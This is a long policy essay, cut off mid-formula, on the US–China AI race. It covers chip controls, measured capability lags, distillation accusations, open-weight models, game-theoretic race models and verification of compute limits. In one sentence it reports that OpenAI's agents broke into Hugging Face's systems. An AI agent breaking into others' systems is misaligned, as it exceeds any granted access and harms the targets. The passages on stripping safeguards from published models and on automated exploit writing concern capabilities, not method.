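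Chinese chips have also made the least progress in replacing Nvidia's for training AI models, where replacing them would matter most. Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement cited in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The companies haven't confirmed this. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers failed to get the training run to finish.

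Beijing sounds more confident than it used to. Xi regularly complained about export controls to President Biden, but neither government mentioned them in its account of the September 2026 summit. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks China's progress with domestic chips explains the change. Triolo suggests that neither government wanted to be seen making a concession, which would explain the silence equally well.

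The effect of the controls is hard to measure because it is hard to estimate how China would have developed without them. Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry, and its own decision to block the H200 cut foreign suppliers' share in 2026, just as an American restriction would have. Worldwide demand for AI chips surged just after the first controls, so Huawei would have grown anyway. Chinese companies also bought heavily before each new restriction, which delayed its effects by a year or more. The full effect of the memory controls will appear only when the stockpile runs out.

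On balance, the case that restrictions have slowed China is stronger for those on tools and memory, because shortages of both are holding Huawei back. The case for restricting chip sales depends on McGuire's claim that Huawei already sells all it can make, which appears to be true now. It will become less true as Chinese output grows, and if UBS is right about 2028, American chips would by then be competing with Huawei's for the same customers.

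The next year should provide better evidence. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute that the November rule stops will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would require stopping about half. Huawei is due to run out of foreign memory at about the same time as data centres need licences to keep serving Chinese customers. If Huawei's output keeps rising in 2027 without imported memory, the argument that China can replace what it has lost will be much stronger.

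## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

In March 2026 the best American AI model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI, which concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". That percentage is almost meaningless. Tests that measure the gap in time mostly put Chinese models four to eight months behind. This gap is real, but much smaller than the two countries' computing power would suggest.

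### What the 2.7 per cent measures

The 2.7 per cent figure comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's rating.

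These ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. With the same votes, the gap would be 1.6 per cent if Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, and 8.4 per cent if it subtracted 1,000.

The difference in points does mean something. On this scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in points. For d = 39 this gives 0.556, so people would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons.

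Arena's ratings also don't show the gap narrowing over the previous year. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, which means users would be expected to prefer o1's answer 51 per cent of the time. Most of the narrowing had happened by then, and the American lead was slightly larger in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 per cent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. These figures can't be compared, because the 2.7 per cent is a percentage of an Arena rating and the 2023 figures are differences in the share of test questions the models got right.

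### The gap in months

A lag in time is easier to interpret. Researchers take a Chinese model's score on a test and find when American models reached it.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date when the leading model wasn't significantly better. To allow for error, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, a generous threshold that a model can meet even if it is probably worse. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to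 six months.

The best open-weight models in that period were Chinese, but "open-weight" and "Chinese" aren't interchangeable. ByteDance keeps the weights of its best model private, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of theirs. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

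In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the gap in hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts allowed at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. AISI also used simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

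AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap in hacking. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. The results also don't show whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI is supposed to advance American leadership in AI, which could bias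 its results, but its finding on hacking matches AISI's on the short tasks.

The newest measurements are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject.

| Tested by | Model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
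| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capabilities | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

China's position doesn't depend on one company. CAISI named Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek had taken the lead by May 2026, and Z.ai probably had the best open-weight model in June.

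### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about how to define the lag. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that a researcher can count from the American model that scored just below the Chinese one, count from the one that scored just above it, or draw a smooth line through each country's scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is therefore more than eight months counting from GPT-5 and five months counting from Gemini.

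The lag can also be short while the gap in ability is large, if the leader has just improved sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching a model OpenAI had released only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the kind of test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Arena's voters preferred its front-end code, which controls what users see on a website, to that of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI and AISI then tested K3 together on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading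 American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's hacking ability is less certain than its other estimates because it comes from this one benchmark of 41 tasks.

A model can be good at making web pages and bad at attacks. Votes also tend to hide differences between strong models, because most people ask for things that every leading model does well. Someone comparing two web pages can see which looks better but not which has more reliable code.

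Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks by training it on similar questions, or even on the questions themselves. At first sight, CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 seem consistent with such tuning.

| Benchmark, with scores in per cent | Public | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
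| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Software attacks (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 is level with the American models on public mathematics and science questions but far behind on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. However, GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public, and the mathematics test is too easy to reveal differences between the three models. The difficulty of the tests therefore probably explains as much of the pattern as whether they are private.

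Other evidence suggests that tuning matters too. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The paper also notes that the private ones may overstate it, because people who run private tests often rent open-weight models from outside hosting companies, and some hosts run the models badly.

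American companies also don't release all their models to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first, and in CAISI's tests it scored 57.2 per cent of the available points on ExploitBench, well above the two American models in the table. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

The last source of disagreement is the compute a model uses while it works. Models do better when they can reason for longer or try again, so test results depend on how much of either the tester allows. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticises CAISI and Epoch for using simple set-ups with a fixed token budget instead of the software that developers train their models to work with. It isn't obvious which country's models this favours.

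Models given the same token budget can also cost very different amounts to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A user could run V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra attempts help a lot if a computer can check which one worked, but they don't help if the task is beyond the model.

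The best estimate is probably that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months on hard, unfamiliar tasks. Including unreleased models would make the gap longer. In everyday programming, many customers may not notice a gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

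### How Chinese laboratories stay close with less compute

Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many, to train GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. By McGuire's figures, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, if compute alone determined how good a model was, a developer with an eleventh of the compute would be about 21 months behind. Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, but the figure would have to be badly wrong to account for the difference between 21 months and less than six.

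Part of the answer is efficient design. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, describes how DeepSeek built its V3 model as a "mixture of experts". The model has 671 billion parameters, divided into many small networks, and for each token it uses only the few networks that seem most relevant, about 37 billion parameters in all. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, and DeepSeek used about 14.8 trillion tokens:

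6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have made the total computation 18 times as large, but the model would probably have been better. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek published these methods, along with a way of training models to reason, called GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a simple rule gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average mark is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Training then makes the successful answers more likely and the failures less likely. GRPO saves scarce memory and processing power because, unlike older methods, it doesn't need a second large model to judge the answers.

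The chip controls may have encouraged work on efficiency. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that after October 2022 Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models and running them with less computing power. But American laboratories can read the same papers and apply the methods on far more chips. More efficient methods reduce the computing power everyone needs to reach a given level, which helps a follower stay close but doesn't by itself put it ahead. Followers also save money because they know which approaches worked and can skip many failed experiments.

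### The argument over distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may account for some of the remaining difference. The method doesn't require very many outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, and those models became much better at mathematics.

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying their models in this way on a large scale, in breach of the companies' terms of use and sometimes through fake accounts. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because it is in the companies' own records, and both companies would gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals.

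DeepSeek has said it didn't deliberately train V3 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, although the web pages it collected contained some. Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. Others have little sympathy for American laboratories that trained their own models on people's writing without asking.

Kimi K3's uneven results could be a sign of distillation, as The Decoder suggests. American models refuse many requests to write attacks, so anyone copying them would have few good examples to learn from. But a laboratory that was short of chips and cut back on training for long, difficult tasks would produce a model with the same weakness, so the results don't show whether Kimi K3 was distilled.

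Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. Copying can't explain all of it, because a developer needs a capable model of its own before a few hundred thousand examples will help much. If American companies manage to block the practice, the lag should grow over the following year, which would be better evidence of copying's role than either side has offered so far.

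### Models that anyone can download

Chinese laboratories have gained many users abroad by giving their models away. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16 per cent for American models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of people with it.

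Usage figures avoid that problem but cover fewer people. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of the tokens in the year to late 2025. The Chinese share of all use outside China is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model and its data exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

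*U.S. Technological Containment* reports that American researchers, including those at companies, use or discuss Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers do, but that American patents almost never mention these models. The paper suggests that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models in formal documents. If so, American firms use them more than they disclose. Hugging Face, an American company, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

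The same paper links the spread of open models to American policy. Around major policy events such as new chip controls, developers made more copies of Chinese language-model projects to work on, about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. There was almost no increase for American projects. The timing suggests a connection, but Chinese laboratories were also releasing much better models in those years, which alone would have attracted developers.

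Chip controls can't undo the spread of Chinese models whose weights have already been released. Officials can stop a shipment of chips at a border or refuse a licence, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive, and a single server with eight H200s has enough memory to run it. A German company running the model on Nvidia chips it already owns could keep doing so even if the United States cut off China's supply of chips entirely.

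The original developer can't recall the weights once they are released. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, who can remove the model's safeguards. Outside developers can also improve the model. In every size class that *U.S. Technological Containment* examined, their best versions matched or beat the official release.

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar capability elsewhere, for instance by distillation, theft or downloading a foreign model. If Chinese laboratories publish comparable models six or eight months later, that is roughly the longest delay an American company can count on from withholding its own.

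The controls can still affect the next generation of models, since Chinese laboratories need chips to train it and to serve their own customers. If Moonshot and Z.ai couldn't train successors to the models they have already published, most businesses would want something better within a year or two. Attackers might still find the published models good enough. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

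## Does a narrow gap between the two countries make AI development less safe?

A narrow gap makes AI development less safe if both countries are racing and each would hate to see the other win. But China's government doesn't appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and the leading American companies are closer to one another than to any Chinese rival. A wider American lead would therefore improve safety less than its supporters expect, and pursuing it could give China a reason to race.

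### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work on AI races usually builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

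Enmity is how much a team dislikes a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with enmity e, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses a safety level s. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is then also its expected payoff. It has no reason to do this as long as

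s(1 − e) ≥ s − d

which simplifies to

s ≤ d/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead | Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

With a lead of 0.5 and full enmity, a leader with a safety level of 0.6 would lose to a follower with a level just under 0.1. The follower would probably cause a disaster, but it prefers a slim chance of success to the leader's victory. If the leader chooses 0.5 instead, the follower can't get ahead even by dropping all its precautions. When the lead is only 0.1, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to be sure of winning.

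These percentages depend on arbitrary units, so they aren't forecasts. They are also the best case when enmity is below 1. If the follower has already dropped most of its precautions, the leader has to go faster to beat it, so any safety level between d and d/e can be stable.

More information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and chance gives each a capability between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win, but one that knows its rival is close behind will cut its precautions. In this example, close races add more risk than lopsided ones remove. When enmity is low and capability matters little, though,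 full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

Extra teams usually add to the danger. In the same example, going from two teams to five with full information raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent.

### How later models change the result

The model treats the race as a single contest, but companies release new AI systems every few months, and one that comes second can still sell its product and try again. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race over many rounds in which teams share the profits in proportion to their speed, so a careful team earns less but doesn't lose everything. The original model also leaves out copying, which lets a follower benefit from the leader's progress, and accidents short of disaster, which might frighten both sides into taking more care. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements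 between teams as a remedy but don't model them.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In other races, they find that it is safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each side to know only its own. They expect small leads to matter most when a new technology is an improved version of an old one. That describes much of recent AI progress, so the original warning about information may still apply.

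In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model in which states can wait until they understand a technology better, a narrower gap can raise or lower the risk, depending on enmity and on how capable the follower is. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so narrowing the gap adds to the danger. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners while it is behind, and the risk falls if it catches up. China is a capable follower, so if its enmity were also high, keeping it slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it draw level.

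*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental support, reporting that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. How players behave in a simplified game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that being behind matters as well as the size of the gap.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when rivals might slow down without an enforceable agreement. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster is zero until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The model is about firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

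Whether the firms race or keep pace with safety research depends on h, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

keeping pace is stable if h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

racing is stable if h ≤ (1 − g)a

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible AI development, a is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b is how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. In one example, g is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, above 1 constant racing isn't stable, and between the limits either outcome is possible. The width of this middle range is (1 − g)b, so it exists only because each firm loses profits when the other advances.

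The example sets h at 0.9. Two firms that start level would each get a payoff of 0.40 from keeping pace with safety research forever, but only about 0.34 from racing. If one firm is slightly ahead and its rival is certain to keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make racing the better choice. If the rival would respond by slowing down too, the leader should slow down.

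Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder because a firm that hides its internal models until release can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information could be harmful, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react. When rivals can respond to each other over time, information also helps them catch cheating.

A country might also pause out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough compared with losing, and both race if they fear it too little. They are most likely to both race when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both would pause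 under some conditions if they trusted each other. Under other conditions, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it, so a wide gap can also be dangerous.

### Would a bigger American lead buy time for safety?

The original model supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a country well ahead can give up some of its lead to improve safety, since the leader can put more effort into safety as the gap, d, grows. Rendall and colleagues report that Aschenbrenner also thought Washington could use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

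This policy could also backfire in the model. The level of safety the leader can maintain is its lead divided by enmity, and a policy may increase both. Suppose American chip controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. Safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Widening the lead helps only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. If China already regards an American victory as a disaster, the controls can't raise enmity much further, so they look better. If China isn't trying to win at all, the leader can take full precautions however small its lead is, and provoking China would remove that option.

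In the model, the lead that matters is over the second-ranked team, whatever its nationality. If Anthropic and OpenAI are the two front-runners, each has to worry about the other first, and a two-year lead over China wouldn't let either slow down safely. A Chinese threat gives both companies a reason to refuse a joint slowdown, so a larger national lead could make one easier to arrange, but it wouldn't produce one by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those firms towards speed.

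China's measured lag limits how long the United States could pause alone. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies continued at the usual pace, a seven-month lead would last about seven months. A government that wanted to keep two months in reserve could pause for five, but only once, because the pause would use up the rest of the lead. Pausing has another limit in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because AI systems that are already ahead of safety research remain dangerous during a pause.

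But Chinese laboratories may not keep up the usual pace without new American models to learn from. The time they would need to catch up is roughly

lag ÷ Chinese speed during the pause, as a share of normal speed

If the United States paused AI development with a seven-month lead, and half of China's progress had come from copying American advances, the lead would last 14 months once the copying stopped. Nobody knows the real share. Copying wouldn't stop at once if American companies left their existing models online, because Chinese developers could keep distilling those models until they had nearly caught up. After that they would have to make their own discoveries with fewer chips, so overtaking would probably take longer than catching up. If American companies had unreleased models, the United States could pause for longer before losing its lead, but theft of a model's weights could end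 that lead immediately.

The risk of theft weakens the case for racing to build a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that theft and cyberattacks, or the threat of them, make a large advantage harder to achieve. It also acknowledges that better security might stop the attacks, and that an intelligence explosion could open a large gap before a rival could steal anything.

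The AI Futures Project thinks a much longer lead is possible. It expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement of the chip controls is weak, but expects a large lead lasting until 2035 or later if enforcement is strong. This is the best version of the argument for a lead, because a country several years ahead could pause for long enough to do serious safety research. The argument still depends on how China reacts and on whether the leading country uses the time for safety work.

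### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Beijing's AI+ Initiative and draft five-year plan are mostly about putting AI to use. The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Commey summarises, calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation and help for developing countries. A government that meant to keep a decisive technology to itself would have little reason to promote all this. However, the plan calls for the free flow only of "non-sensitive" resources, so Beijing could still withhold whatever it considers important.

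Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues report that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that his company's goal is artificial general intelligence. Executives can use such language to attract staff and investors, as American executives do, but DeepSeek's research suggests that the company is serious about this goal. Companies can pursue such goals without a national programme, though.

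China isn't spending as though it were in an all-out race. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, and Lynch's ratio of 23 to one implies about $12 billion in China. Private investment usually means money that outside investors put into companies, so it leaves out state funds and what Alibaba spends from its own revenue. But economists estimate state-guided funds at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, or only about $8 billion a year. The AI Futures Project, citing public reports, says Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. The low spending could reflect a shortage of chips as well as a lack of urgency.

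Beijing's decision to block most imports of Nvidia's H200 is stronger evidence that China isn't racing to build superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and believed that the first country to build it would dominate the world, would be unlikely to turn away chips. The decision makes more sense for a government planning for a long competition in which self-sufficiency matters more than speed. Rendall and colleagues think Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it agreed to sell the chips.

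China also shows little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Its leading laboratories publish their methods and give away the weights of models close to their best. CSIS predicted instead that Beijing would concentrate computing power so that at least one laboratory could nearly match the Americans, and would hide the effort, perhaps by putting data centres at aluminium smelters, where their electricity use wouldn't stand out. CSIS thought the United States might then learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late.

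A secret Chinese programme large enough to compete would be hard to hide. The AI Futures Project imagined a Chinese national project with 10 per cent of the world's compute. China can use only about an eighth of the world's compute, including chips it rents abroad, so the project would take about four-fifths of what China has available. Alibaba, ByteDance and others couldn't serve hundreds of millions of users with what was left. A smaller secret project is possible, but it would have far less compute than the leading American companies.

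The most explicit official call for a race came from Washington in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. No comparable Chinese proposal is public. Most likely, several Chinese companies want to reach the frontier, while their government cares more about deployment and independence from American suppliers. The government's priorities could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

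### China in the American debate over slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown were using China as an argument in 2025. That October, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to Alibaba's roadmap and replied that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

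The debate grew in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. His proposals included placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. A company can admit evaluators whatever China does, but a long slowdown would need either Chinese participation or a lead over China large enough to give up part of it.

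Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Some critics objected for reasons unrelated to China, warning that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

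President Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would continue to do so, and that whoever wins AI wins. If a single victory does decide everything, the race model predicts that the danger is greatest. His answer also assumes that slowing down means falling behind. A long pause by the United States alone probably would mean that, but a pause of a few months would fit within its present lead. The letter asked for less than either pause. The two countries could develop tools for pacing AI, such as ways to check what the other is training, before anyone agreed to slow down.

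## What the two countries can agree on about AI

The United States and China can most easily agree on measures that burden both about equally, such as warning each other when an AI system does something dangerous. Both governments accept this in principle, but by early December 2026 the warning channel didn't appear to be working, and neither had published an agreed text on military AI. Agreement on limits to chips or models is much further off, because almost any limit would favour one side.

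### Who gains from a limit

A limit on compute can favour either country, depending on how negotiators write it. Suppose the United States has five units of compute and China has one, roughly the ratio that the AI Futures Project estimated for advanced chips in 2024. A freeze would keep that ratio, and so would halving both totals, which would leave China with half a unit. A common ceiling of one unit would make the countries equal, but the United States would have to give up four-fifths of its compute and China none. Washington is very unlikely to accept the ceiling, and Beijing has little reason to accept a freeze while its chip production is growing.

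Naval arms control between the world wars had the same problem with unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese officers thought the ratio was meant to keep their country inferior, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. The treaty still held for more than a decade, so unequal limits can last for years. China makes an argument similar to the Japanese officers' today when it refuses to join nuclear arms reductions with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are several times larger than its own.

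A ban on publishing model weights would hurt China more than the United States. Chinese laboratories have won most of their foreign users by giving models away, while the leading American companies mainly sell access to closed ones. Such a ban would have a real safety benefit, because attackers can strip the safeguards from a published model, but Beijing could reasonably suspect that it was also meant to protect American sales.

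The two countries have less to bargain over on data. Since April 2025 a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, and China's data security law already limits transfers the other way. Looser rules would help companies that operate in both countries but do little to improve either country's language models.

General limits on deployment would hurt China's plans to use AI throughout its industry. Military uses are different because both countries' armed forces want them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Both sides would therefore give something up by limiting automated decisions, though the side with weaker conventional forces might think it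 was giving up more.

The two countries can exchange warnings about accidents without disadvantaging the one that is behind. Sharing methods for testing models is harder. A good test of hacking ability helps a government find dangerous models, but developers can also train their models on it to make them better at hacking.

### What inspectors could count

The first Soviet-American agreement on offensive nuclear arms, in 1972, limited missile launchers partly because satellites could photograph them. In AI, chips and large data centres are the nearest equivalent. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced processors and the memory they need, so their sales records would give inspectors a starting count of chips. Large data centres need electrical substations and cooling equipment that show up in satellite photographs. Inspectors could then visit the sites and check the chips' serial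 numbers against a declared list.

A count wouldn't show what the chips were doing, since the same ones can train a model or answer users' questions. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips to see whether the records matched the training that the developer had declared. If a share f of the chips held a record of undeclared work, the chance that a sample of n chips would include at least one of them is

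1 − (1 − f)^n

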